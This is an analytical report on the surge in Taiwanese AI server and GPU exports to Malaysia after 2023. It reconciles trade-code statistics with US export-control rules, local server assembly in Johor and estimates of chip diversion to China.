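# The surge in AI server and GPU imports into Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam after 2023

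## AI servers, US export controls and where an imported server can end up

After 2023 Malaysia, and on a smaller scale Thailand and Vietnam, began to import large numbers of AI servers, the data-centre computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Most of them came from factories in Taiwan and contained processors from the American company Nvidia. US law requires a licence to send Nvidia's advanced processors to China, and the imports climbed soon after the US government tightened that law in October 2023. US officials therefore suspect that some of the hardware went on to China. But companies were also building data centres and server factories in Malaysia, many of them in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore, and these need servers and parts too.

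In March 2023 Taiwan exported $3.4 million worth of computer systems to Malaysia. Two years later the monthly figure was $1.87 billion according to SemiMedia, and $2.4 billion according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The TrendForce article also put Malaysia's imports of graphics processors at $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion for all of 2024. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China from all countries by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). No public record links these trade figures to the smuggling estimate. Import figures don't show whether a server that landed in Malaysia is now in Johor, in Japan, in a warehouse or in Shenzhen.

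### The hardware, its price and its makers

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but most AI work uses the same arithmetic. An AI server commonly holds eight GPUs in one chassis, with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Nvidia also sells a larger system in which 72 GPUs fill a cabinet, or rack, and work as one machine. Newer GPUs do the work of several older ones, so analysts often convert a mixed batch into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would supply the same computing capacity. For example, Epoch AI counts the roughly 80,000 chips in one alleged smuggling operation, half of them the later B200 model, as 141,000 H100-equivalents.

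Sellers rarely publish prices, but a large purchase can be used to estimate an average. Epoch AI cites press figures for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs. That is about $34,000 per GPU, or $270,000 for an eight-GPU server. The newest machines cost more. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported Chinese prices of up to $3.4 million for a server with B300 chips, five to six times the US price, which implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. The US price could be much higher, since *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (The Star, 2026) describes the Chinese price only as "more than double" the American one. Extrapolating these per-GPU prices to a 72-GPU rack gives $2.4 million to $6 million, excluding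 whatever the rack's extra switches and cooling add.

These prices make it possible to compare trade statistics, which are in dollars, with smuggling estimates, which are in chips. At $34,000 a GPU, Malaysia's $6.45 billion would have bought about 190,000 GPUs if all of it had gone on AI servers. Some of it surely went on other goods, since, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, it is impossible to tell an AI server from a cheap laptop by customs code alone.

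Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then mount the chips on boards and assemble the servers. A cloud company or a reseller buys the servers and installs them in a data centre, which supplies the space, power and cooling. Taiwan's role in this supply chain has become very large. Chatterjee (2026), in *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?*, put Taiwan's exports for January to August 2026 at $574.3 billion, with data-processing machines making up a third.

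Some server assembly has moved to Malaysia. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023, and the American company Super Micro began shipping from new capacity there in late 2024, with an output of up to 5,000 racks a month. GPU boards imported into Malaysia can therefore be re-exported inside finished servers.

Nvidia's accounts do not show where the chips went, because Nvidia reports revenue by customers' billing address. For example, Fortune reported that customers billed in Singapore brought in about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, while shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1 to 2%.

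### Which countries needed a licence, and when

US export law can apply to a server even when it is built and sold outside the United States. A server that a Taiwanese company builds in Taiwan is covered if its chips are the "direct product" of American technology or software, and a later sale from Malaysia to another country may need a separate licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

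BIS first controlled advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on 7 October 2022. The licence requirement covered exports to China and Macau (Latham & Watkins, *US Department of Commerce Continues to Expand Export Controls Related to Semiconductors*, 2023). A buyer in Malaysia, Thailand or Vietnam needed no licence, even if the buyer was owned by a Chinese company.

A year later, BIS expanded both the list of controlled chips and the list of destinations that required a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, required a licence for every destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (countries that raise national-security or missile concerns, or that are under a US arms embargo), unless the country also belonged to partner groups A:5 or A:6. The rule treated Vietnam differently from Malaysia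 and Thailand. BIS's official list of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, places Vietnam in Group D and the other two only in Group B, which covers many ordinary trading partners. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026) gives Vietnam's subgroups as D:1 and D:3, and membership in D:1 is enough to trigger the licence requirement.

From November 2023, an exporter needed a licence to send an Nvidia server to Hanoi but, for most buyers, did not need one to send the same server to Johor. The licence requirement made exports to Vietnam harder and slower but did not ban them, because BIS applied a presumption of approval to such destinations. The Council therefore overstates the rule when it writes that Vietnam's status prevents access to leading AI chips. The rule also included a temporary general licence, valid to the end of 2025, that let foreign-owned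 plants in countries like Vietnam continue assembling and testing servers for permitted users elsewhere.

The 2023 rule also contained a test based on the buyer's ownership, which applied in every country. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, even in countries outside Group D, an exporter needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China. An exporter therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but could supply a Malaysian or American company there without one, and no US official reviewed those sales in advance.

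In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended export licensing to most of the world. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes its three tiers: exemption for close allies, presumed approval for a middle group, and presumed denial for China and similar destinations. Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam were all in the middle group. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It stopped enforcing the rule but had not formally repealed it by mid-2026.

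That partial repeal caused confusion. It was unclear whether Chinese AI companies had used the opening to buy advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). BIS did not clarify the rule until 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* summarises its guidance, which was that the ownership test of November 2023 had applied throughout. On that reading, a supplier who shipped a server to a Chinese subsidiary in Johor without a licence in late 2025 broke the law, even if the server stayed where it was delivered.

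Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025) described a draft US rule that became public in July 2025, citing people familiar with it. The rule would have required licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand, to stop smuggling through the two countries. Companies from the US and a few dozen friendly nations could have kept shipping without a licence for a few months, and exemptions would have protected steps such as chip packaging. The draft did not address security conditions for US chips in overseas data centres. BIS had not finalised it, and Miller & Chevalier's review of the agency's work up to June 2026 records no such rule. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a later draft that called for permits worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

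| Did an exporter need a US licence? | Malaysia and Thailand | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | No | No |
| From 17 November 2023 | Only for buyers with a Chinese or other embargoed-country parent | Yes, with approval presumed for most buyers |
| Under the AI diffusion rule, due to bind on 15 May 2025 | On paper; BIS did not enforce it, and the 2023 ownership test continued | The 2023 requirement continued |
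| Under the July 2025 draft | Yes, had BIS adopted it | No change |

### One server, four outcomes

Take a single eight-GPU server that leaves a factory in Taiwan with papers naming a company in Johor.

If a company clears a server through Malaysian customs, then sells and ships it to a data centre in Japan, the server is a re-export. Malaysia's statistics should show it twice, as an import and as an export. The sale is lawful as long as the new buyer needs no licence or the seller has one. A GPU board that arrives as a part and leaves in a Malaysian-built rack also counts as a re-export.

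A server may only change ships at a Malaysian port, which is called transshipment and is routine in any large port. It may then never enter Malaysia's import figures, although Taiwan may have recorded Malaysia as the destination. In that case the mirror statistics, the two countries' separate records of the same trade, will disagree. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, described something similar when he said Washington wanted to prevent cases where servers "suddenly move to another ship."

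Diversion is illegal, and it can follow either route. The Johor company may be a front, or may lie to its supplier about the end user, and the server goes to Shenzhen. According to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, brokers usually divert equipment by buying it lawfully in another country and then forwarding it to China. In customs records, a diverted server may look like an ordinary re-export or a transshipment. If the exporter declares it as something else, it may not appear as a server.

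In the last case, called remote access, the server stays in a rack in Johor while a Chinese company uses it over a network. The company can also bring in its data by hand. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia servers there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. Epoch AI leaves remote access out of its smuggling estimate. It noted in April 2026 that US rules generally permitted remote access, subject to checks on the user and the use, but a US rule of November 2026 has since restricted it. Remote access gives China computing power, as diversion does, but a search for missing hardware would not detect it.

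### The balance

Every imported server has to be somewhere, which gives an identity:

**imports = servers installed locally + lawful re-exports + stock in warehouses or transit + diverted hardware**

The term for local installation needs to be split into servers that Chinese companies use and servers that everyone else uses, because Chinese demand is otherwise easily mistaken for evidence of smuggling. Tom's Hardware cites media reports that Chinese clients are the main customers of Malaysia's cloud data centres. If so, Chinese demand could account for a large part of the imports without any server leaving Malaysia. One would expect imports to surge as US controls tightened whether the servers were for Chinese companies to use in Malaysia or for smuggling. A server in a Malaysian data centre counts as installed regardless of who owns it or whether its supplier had a licence, since the same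 machine could otherwise be counted twice on the right-hand side.

Nobody can directly observe how much hardware is diverted for the country as a whole, so the natural way to estimate it is to subtract installed, re-exported and stocked hardware from imports. The result is sensitive to errors in those figures. If imports are 100 and the best estimates are 60 installed, 20 re-exported and 10 in stock, the remainder is 10. An error of up to a sixth either way in the installed figure alone could put the remainder anywhere from zero to 20. A rack assembled in Johor also leaves at a higher price than its parts had on arrival, so export values overstate how much of the imports they account for. And hardware that smugglers merely transship through a Malaysian port may be missing from import figures altogether, so traced diversion could in principle exceed the remainder.

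US law requires exporters to make checks before a sale, but there are fewer duties to account for servers after delivery. The 2023 rule added five "red flags", warning signs that call for further checks, and Greenberg Traurig stresses that a seller must find out who ultimately owns its customer. After delivery, TrendForce notes, Nvidia has no obligation to disclose where its GPUs physically go, and Malaysia did not require a permit to export such chips until July 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that there is "no evidence" of diversion, but his statement does not show where the servers are.

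Anyone who infers diversion from trade figures should first show that imports exceed the highest plausible total for local installation, lawful re-export and stock. If they do, it is then up to the importers and data-centre operators to account for the difference, since they hold the serial numbers and can show where the machines are. Their failure to do so still wouldn't prove that the hardware is in China, because the gap could also consist of laptops under the same customs code or servers in a third country.

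## How much equipment Malaysia imported, and what the trade codes show

Imports are the best-documented part of the balance, but published figures differ even for a single month, mostly because there is no customs code for "AI server". Each analyst chooses the closest codes and adds them up. Taiwan's records are fairly detailed up to April 2025. After that, the available evidence is much less detailed and supports a range rather than an exact count.

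### Who counts the trade, and under which codes

Most of the figures quoted about Malaysia come from Taiwan's International Trade Administration (ITA), which publishes monthly exports by product and destination. Taiwan's finance ministry compiles total exports, which reached $640.75 billion in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's exports, imports, trade surplus smash records in 2025* (2026). The US Census Bureau keeps US trade records, and the Department of Statistics Malaysia (DOSM) keeps Malaysia's. The United Nations' Comtrade database collects national trade reports from around the world.

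The import figures all use HS codes. The first two digits give a chapter (84 is machinery), four digits give a heading (8471 is computers), and six give a subheading. Countries share the codes only up to the sixth digit. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve, counts three subheadings as AI hardware: 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. The World Trade Organization's definition covers roughly 100 product lines, including raw silicon, and is too broad for tracing servers. Even the three subheadings include goods other than AI hardware.

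| HS code | Official description, shortened | AI hardware under it | What else is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.30 | Portable computers | None | Laptops |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete servers, such as Nvidia's DGX | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of data-processing machines | Baseboards that carry the GPUs, such as Nvidia's HGX | Other computer units without a code of their own |
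| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Graphics cards | Gaming cards and ordinary computer parts |
| 8542.31 | Processors, as integrated circuits | Bare GPU chips | Other processor chips |

The last code, 8542.31, is nearly useless for tracking GPUs. The US has a ten-digit code for GPUs within it, but de Soyres and colleagues found that imports under that code fall far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. They attribute the gap to GPUs usually crossing borders already mounted on cards or inside servers. A reported dollar value for Malaysia's "GPU imports" therefore almost certainly refers to boards, servers and parts.

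Laptops have their own subheading within heading 8471, so trade data at that level can distinguish them from AI servers. Tom's Hardware's warning that customs codes cannot separate an AI server from a cheap laptop is true only of the heading as a whole.

### The Taiwanese record up to April 2025

Nearly everything written about the surge relies on two data series. One appears in Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, which drew on a post by Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and export controls. The X user @kakashiii111 compiled the other from the same Taiwanese data, and Nenni reposted it in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*. The @kakashiii111 post calls the goods "GPUs" and gives no HS code.

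| Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, $ million | Heim / Tom's Hardware series | @kakashiii111 series |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 817 |
| 2023 | – | 1,276 |
| 2024 | – | 4,877 |
| March 2023 | 3.4 | about 56 (implied) |
| March 2024 | 402 | – |
| January 2025 | – | 1,120 |
| February 2025 | – | 627 |
| March 2025 | 1,874 | 1,960 |
| April 2025 | perhaps 2,401 | 2,740 |
| January to April 2025 | – | 6,450 |

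The table has no American column because neither series covers hardware sent from the United States. The US Census Bureau records American exports by trade code and destination. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) uses Census figures for trade with Taiwan but has no line for Malaysia. A Singaporean fraud case shows that some American shipments did reach Malaysia, so the Taiwanese figures leave out part of the total.

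### Why March 2025 has three values

Reports give Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in March 2025 as $1.87 billion, $1.96 billion and $2.40 billion. All three go back to the ITA.

The $1.87 billion is most likely the value of a single subheading, 8471.80, because Heim's post refers to "HS84718". According to Tom's Hardware, the figure covers all of heading 8471, and the ITA offers no finer breakdown. But the Federal Reserve's data include Taiwanese exports at the six-digit level, so finer figures exist. The March 2023 value of $3.4 million also suggests a narrower category, since it is very little for a month of Taiwan's exports to Malaysia of all computers, disk drives and keyboards.

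The $1.96 billion comes from the @kakashiii111 series, which probably combines 8471.80, the parts code and a third category, perhaps 8471.50, worth about $25 million in both March 2023 and March 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan also sent Malaysia $60.83 million of computer parts in March 2025. Adding those parts to the $1.874 billion of 8471.80 gives $1.935 billion, about $25 million less than the series total. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* compares March 2025 with March 2023, and a 3,400% rise to $1.96 billion implies a starting value of about $56 million. The $3.4 million of 8471.80 and $27.04 million of parts in March 2023 add up to about $30 million, which is again about $25 million short. These estimates use rounded numbers, and only @kakashiii111 could confirm what the series includes.

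TrendForce's $2.40 billion doesn't fit as a March figure. If it covered a wider set of codes, TrendForce's figure for March 2024 would also be higher than the one in Tom's Hardware, but it is lower, at $161 million against $402 million. The month is most likely mislabelled. The article appeared on 12 May 2025, calls the $2.40 billion the "latest data", and elsewhere discusses April. If the figure is April's value for 8471.80, it is reasonably consistent with the wider series' $2.74 billion, though parts and the third category would then have jumped from about $86 million in March to about $340 million in April.

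That leaves $1.87 billion for the main code in March and $1.96 billion for the wider group, a difference of under 5%. The three figures are easier to reconcile than they look, and none of them is a count of GPUs.

### Growth from almost nothing

Headlines reported growth of both 55,000% and 3,400% for the same trade. Both figures compare March 2025 with March 2023, but the first starts from $3.4 million and the second from about $56 million, 16 times as much. At the average price worked out earlier, $270,000 for an eight-GPU server, $3.4 million buys about a dozen servers. One more order of that size shipped from Taiwan in March 2023 would have cut the 55,000% to 27,500%, with no change in what Malaysia received in 2025.

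Imports in the wider series averaged $106 million a month in 2023, $406 million in 2024 and $1.61 billion in the first four months of 2025, roughly quadrupling each time. The 2025 monthly totals varied widely. February's was little more than half of January's, and March and April together made up 73% of the four-month total.

The absolute numbers matter more for the balance anyway. An extra $1.2 billion a month needs somewhere to go, whatever the percentage.

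### Boards or finished servers

If most of the surge was recorded under code 8471.80, Malaysia was probably importing more GPU boards than complete servers. The code's official description is too vague to establish that, and exporters do not always file the same product under the same code. We can test this with trade between Taiwan and the United States, because the Federal Reserve published both countries' monthly records of it. The totals below are sums of those monthly records.

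| Taiwan to US, $ billion | 2024, Taiwan's records | 2024, US records | July 2025, Taiwan's records | July 2025, US records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (processing units) | 15.9 | 15.9 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| 8471.80 (other units) | 31.8 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 8473.30 (parts) | 6.8 | 25.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| All three | 54.5 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 12.9 |

In 2024, US and Taiwanese figures for Taiwan's exports to the US matched almost exactly for complete servers (8471.50) but differed widely for "other units" (8471.80) and "parts". American importers evidently recorded as "parts" much of what Taiwanese exporters recorded as "other units". The same pattern held from January to April 2025, when Malaysia's imports surged. It suggests that Taiwan's 8471.80 exports were mostly boards and modules at the time, since both countries were recording complete servers under 8471.50. By July 2025 the pattern had changed,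 and the US was recording a good deal of equipment under 8471.50 that Taiwan recorded under other codes.

Goods shipped to Malaysia may differ from those shipped to America, so this evidence is only suggestive. But a GPU board needs a chassis, processors and a power supply before anyone can use it, and some of these boards presumably went into the racks that Wiwynn and Super Micro assemble in Johor.

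The table also shows that mirror statistics can mislead. Under code 8471.80 alone, Taiwan recorded $25 billion more in exports to the United States in 2024 than the United States recorded in imports from Taiwan. Including the parts code removes nearly three-quarters of that gap. With all three codes combined, the annual totals still differ by $6.9 billion, or about 15% of the US figure, although nobody suspects large-scale smuggling in this trade. Goods in transit over the new year, different valuations and the use of other codes could each explain some of the difference. A proportionally similar gap between Taiwanese and Malaysian records would therefore be weak evidence of anything. For the 2024 Malaysian trade, such a gap would be about $700 million.

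### What Malaysia's own figures add

Malaysia's headline statistics group imports by use instead of by HS code. DOSM's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* for April 2025 put imports of capital goods, meaning machinery and equipment for businesses, at RM23.6 billion, up 114.1% from a year earlier. The increase was about RM12.6 billion, or $2.9 billion at 4.4 ringgit to the dollar. Taiwan recorded $2.74 billion of exports to Malaysia that month in the wider series.

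The close match means that most of April's hardware probably cleared Malaysian customs as an import, whatever happened to it afterwards. If the Taiwanese shipments had only changed ships at a Malaysian port, Malaysia's imports should not have jumped by the same amount in the same month. The bulletin does not identify the capital goods as servers, and a few large pieces of factory equipment can move a monthly total. One month is also a small sample. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if machinery imports of this size had no connection to Taiwan's record exports.

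The categories become less helpful later in the year. In December 2025 capital-goods imports were RM15.3 billion, 11.8% lower than a year earlier and about a third below April, according to DOSM's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026). But DOSM counts parts of capital goods as intermediate goods, and imports of those parts rose by 8.3%. If importers began to declare GPU boards as parts, as American importers seem to do, recorded capital-goods imports would fall even if just as many boards arrived. Imports of electrical and electronic products, from a different breakdown of the same data, rose by RM8.9 billion from a year earlier. Imports from Taiwan also rose, while those from the United States and Singapore fell.

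### The rest of 2025 and 2026

The two Taiwanese series end in spring 2025, with exports at $6.45 billion for the year by the end of April. The full-year total would have been $9.7 billion if exports had then dropped back to the 2024 average of $406 million a month, or $19.3 billion if they had stayed at the January-to-April average.

The bank ING supplies a useful check: Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia rose by 89.6% in 2025. Suppose that everything other than the computer hardware grew by 23.4%, the rate at which Taiwan's worldwide exports of chips and other electrical goods grew that year according to Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China*. Write *H* for the 2025 hardware total and *X* for Taiwan's total exports to Malaysia in 2024, both in billions of dollars. Then:

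**0.896 × X = (H − 4.88) + 0.234 × (X − 4.88)**

If *H* is 9.7, *X* is $5.6 billion. That would leave only about $700 million for everything else Taiwan sold to Malaysia in 2024, including chips, which is hard to believe of a country with a large semiconductor industry. If *H* is 19.3, *X* is about $20 billion, which is much more plausible. The weak point is the assumed 23.4%, because Taiwan could have sent Malaysia far more chips for packaging in 2025, which would make *H* lower. But the low estimate is right only if everything else grew at a remarkable rate, so a 2025 total in the upper half of the range, roughly $15 billion to $19 billion, seems more likely.

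Taiwan exported enough to make a Malaysian total of $19.3 billion possible. Its worldwide exports under chapter 84, which includes all the codes for servers and their parts, rose from $123.3 billion in 2024 to $238.6 billion in 2025. The United States took $145.8 billion of the 2025 exports, according to the same Tom's Hardware article. Other countries therefore took about $93 billion, up from $59 billion in 2024, and Malaysia's $19.3 billion would be about a fifth of that.

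For 2026 the figures are broader still.

| Measure | Period | Value | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, imports of all goods | January to August 2026 | RM1.16 trillion | +22.4% |
| Malaysia, imports of all goods | August 2026 | RM163 billion | +41.1% |
| Malaysia, imports and exports of all goods | October 2026 | RM436.6 billion | +58% |
| Taiwan, exports of all goods to all countries | January to August 2026 | $574.3 billion | +44.2% |

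The Malaysian import figures come from Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 31.2 pct year on year in first eight months* (2026), the October figure from The Star's *Malaysia's trade rises 58% to RM436.6bil in Oct* (2026), and the Taiwanese total from Chatterjee. Data-processing machines made up a third of the Taiwanese total and were worth about $192 billion, already four-fifths of what Taiwan exported in all of 2025 under chapter 84, a much wider category. Taiwan was shipping more computers than ever, and Malaysia was importing more of everything. These totals cannot show how much of Malaysia's import growth came from Taiwan's computer exports, so a 2026 server figure extrapolated from them would be a guess.

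### Did buyers rush to beat the May 2025 deadline?

Heim posted the Taiwanese data on 15 April 2025, a month before exporters had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. He described the pattern under trade code "HS84718" as consistent with AI chips and suggested two innocent explanations: buyers could be rushing to import before the deadline, or companies could be processing the hardware in Malaysia before sending it elsewhere. Both could be true, and the evidence that the shipments were mostly boards fits the processing explanation fairly well.

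Even a legitimate buyer had reason to rush servers in by 14 May, because later shipments would have needed a licence under the BIS rule. But BIS issued that rule only in January 2025, so it cannot have started the surge. Tom's Hardware dates the acceleration to December 2023, soon after the earlier round of controls, and exports to Malaysia nearly quadrupled in 2024.

The rush prompted by the diffusion rule accounts for perhaps a third of the January-to-April 2025 trade at most. January is a reasonable baseline, because buyers probably placed most of that month's orders before BIS published the rule. Exports were $1.12 billion in January, and those in March and April exceeded that monthly rate by a total of about $2.5 billion, or 38% of the four-month total. Some of this excess would have come anyway as Nvidia's newer, more expensive models reached the market, and exporters were also hurrying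 because they feared US tariffs.

If buyers had only brought their purchases forward, imports should have fallen afterwards, and the Federal Reserve's data offer some support for this. Taiwan's exports of AI-related goods to countries other than the US fell from 14.0% of its GDP in the first quarter of 2025 to 9.4% in the second, or from roughly $31 billion to $21 billion. De Soyres and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have redirected hardware to American customers, whose purchases were rising fast. Malaysia cannot account for most of the fall, since it took only $3.7 billion in the whole first quarter and $2.74 billion in April alone.

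Import records for the same three codes support the same conclusion. Subtracting the US, the EU, Mexico, and China with Hong Kong from the world total leaves $9.8 billion for all other countries in April 2025, $9.5 billion in May, $6.9 billion in June and $8.1 billion in July. A drop in June would be expected after a rush, and its size is close to Malaysia's entire April trade. But the remainder covers dozens of countries, and any that report late to the UN would make recent months look low.

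However, ING's growth rate for the whole year is very hard to reconcile with a lasting collapse. The evidence is too indirect for a firm conclusion, but imports seem likely to have dipped in the summer of 2025 and unlikely to have returned to 2024 levels. The Trump administration's last-minute decision to drop the rule also makes the test harder to interpret, because buyers who had been rushing their orders could keep ordering. Taiwan's monthly exports under 8471.80 for May to August 2025 would settle most of the question.

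Even a small rush affects the balance, because hardware that arrives early has to wait for a building, power or an assembly line. Up to $2.5 billion of equipment could therefore have been sitting in Malaysian warehouses in mid-2025 without any having gone missing.

### Goods that pass through Singapore

If servers worth $100 million are shipped from Taiwan to Singapore and then on to Johor, Taiwan records an export to Singapore, Singapore records an import and a re-export, and Malaysia records an import. An analyst who adds Singapore's imports to Malaysia's will count the servers twice, for a total of $200 million, and one who relies on Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia will miss them entirely.

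The batch can also create a false gap between the mirror statistics. DOSM lists imports by country of origin, so Malaysia may record the servers as Taiwanese, while Taiwan records no exports to Malaysia. Malaysia would then appear to have imported $100 million more from Taiwan than Taiwan exported to it.

This happened with servers in a fraud case that Singapore brought against three men in March 2025. Singapore's government said the servers had been shipped from the United States to Singapore and then on to Malaysia, and that it did not know their final destination (Fortune, 2025). Fortune put the value of the case at about $390 million, equal to 8% of Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia in 2024. None of that amount should appear in those exports, because the servers came through the United States and Singapore. It is safest to count each machine once, when it enters Malaysia, and to leave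 Singapore's imports out of the sum.

Billing causes a separate kind of double counting. A company in Singapore can pay for servers that ship directly from Taiwan to Johor. Customs records then show a shipment to Malaysia, while Nvidia's accounts show revenue from Singapore, so adding the two counts the same chips twice.

Comparing import values with Nvidia's revenue is also risky. The @kakashiii111 post divides Malaysia's imports for February to April 2025, $5.33 billion, by Nvidia's expected revenue of $43 billion for the quarter, and concludes that Malaysia accounted for around 13% of it. The division gives 12.4%, and the true share was probably lower because the customs value of a finished board or server includes other companies' components and the assembler's margin, which aren't part of Nvidia's revenue.

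## How much was assembled in Malaysia and exported lawfully

The first amount to subtract from Malaysia's imports is the hardware that was exported again inside finished machines. A middle estimate for 2025 is about $2.6 billion of imports, but defensible assumptions give anything from $0.4 billion to $6.8 billion. Most of the range comes from not knowing how many of the computers Malaysia exports contain GPUs.

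### From board to rack

A manufacturer first solders chips onto circuit boards. Most GPU boards seem to reach Malaysia finished, under customs code 8471.80 or the parts code 8473.30. The motherboards, which hold a server's ordinary processors, can come from a Malaysian factory. Workers then fit the boards, memory and power supplies into a chassis to make a server, which exporters declare under 8471.50. During rack integration, the next step, workers mount many servers in one cabinet with switches, cables and cooling. Exporters declare the rack under 8471.50 or 8471.49, the code for computers shipped as a complete system.

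Before shipping, the plant runs the rack under load to find faults. This doesn't change the customs code, but it takes a lot of electricity. According to AllMind's *SMCI Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Supermicro (Super Micro Computer) had 52 megawatts of power capacity in place across its plants. If the company used all of it to test 100-kilowatt racks, it could test about 520 at a time.

Subtracting exports of 8471.80 from imports of 8471.80 would miss every board that left inside a rack, because a board can enter under one code and leave under another. Malaysia's statistics avoid this problem by putting computers, their parts and office machines in a single category, but that category also includes laptops, disk drives and other machines unrelated to AI.

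### The plants in Johor

Wiwynn planned its Johor site before the AI boom. Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan firm invests RM200 million for server plant in Johor* (2021) described a rack-integration plant that would serve Southeast Asia. Work on a second plant, for server motherboards, began in June 2022, according to *Wiwynn Kickstarts Its Phase II Server Plant In Johor, Malaysia* (2022), a release from MIDA, Malaysia's investment authority. Wiwynn invested about $65 million more that August. The rack plant opened on 12 October 2023, and Lee and Wu, in *Wiwynn's Malaysia site begins phase 1 mass production*, expected the motherboard line to follow in the second half of 2024.

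Supermicro's Johor site came later, and the output reported for it, up to 5,000 racks a month, is almost certainly the company's worldwide capacity. TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* took the figure from Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, but Supermicro (2023) had announced the same number as the combined capacity of its plants in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia a year before the Johor site shipped anything. A later Supermicro shareholder letter raised the target to 6,000 racks a month, again for all four countries.

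Even the worldwide figure is the plants' capacity, and actual output was much lower. MarketBeat's *Super Micro Computer Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* gives the company's revenue as $4.6 billion for the first three months of 2025. If it had sold 5,000 racks in each of those months, the average rack would have brought in about $307,000, little more than the price of one eight-GPU server.

| Plant | Work | Start | Published capacity |
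|---|---|---|---|
| Wiwynn, phase I | Rack integration | 2023 | None given |
| Wiwynn, phase II | Server motherboards | 2024 | None given |
| Supermicro | Servers and racks | Late 2024 or early 2025 | Only a worldwide figure: 5,000 racks a month, later 6,000 |

Supermicro's Johor plant was probably still small when Malaysia's imports surged in March and April 2025. The company told investors that spring that its Malaysian campus had begun shipping, but in October it was advertising for assembly-line workers at Senai, in Johor, and late that year it still listed Malaysia among the sites "coming online". Any of the spring's boards that were assembled locally therefore more likely went to Wiwynn, which TrendForce's article calls the Taiwanese server manufacturer with the largest presence in Malaysia.

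### What Malaysia sold abroad

The United States is the obvious market for AI racks, and it is the one destination with usable figures for computers.

| Period | Goods | Destination | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Computers, parts and office machines | United States | about RM20.3 billion ($4.4 billion) |
| 2025 | Computers (heading 8471) | United States | $4.18 billion |
| 2025 | Parts for computers and office machines (heading 8473) | United States | $1.59 billion |
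| November 2025 | Computers, parts and office machines | All countries | RM6.7 billion |
| December 2025 | Computers, parts and office machines | All countries | RM12.6 billion |
| January 2026 | Computers, parts and office machines | All countries | RM7.2 billion |

The 2024 value is calculated from percentages in The Star's *Malaysia, US trade rises to RM325.2bil in 2024, driven by E&E exports* (2025). The 2025 values are UN data from Trading Economics' *Malaysia Exports of machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers to United States*. The monthly values come from the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Monthly External Trade Statistics* (2026).

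The 2024 and 2025 figures for exports to the United States cover slightly different goods. Computers and parts came to $5.8 billion in 2025. Adding $1.3 billion of printing machinery, some of which probably counts as office machines in the 2024 figure, gives $7.1 billion. Exports to the United States therefore grew by between $1.4 billion and $2.7 billion. Malaysia's imports of server hardware from Taiwan grew by $4.8 billion in the same year on the lowest estimate. Taiwan shipped Malaysia $4.7 billion of this hardware in March and April alone. Even if all the computers and parts that Malaysia sold to the United States in 2025 had been AI hardware, those sales would only just have absorbed these two months of imports.

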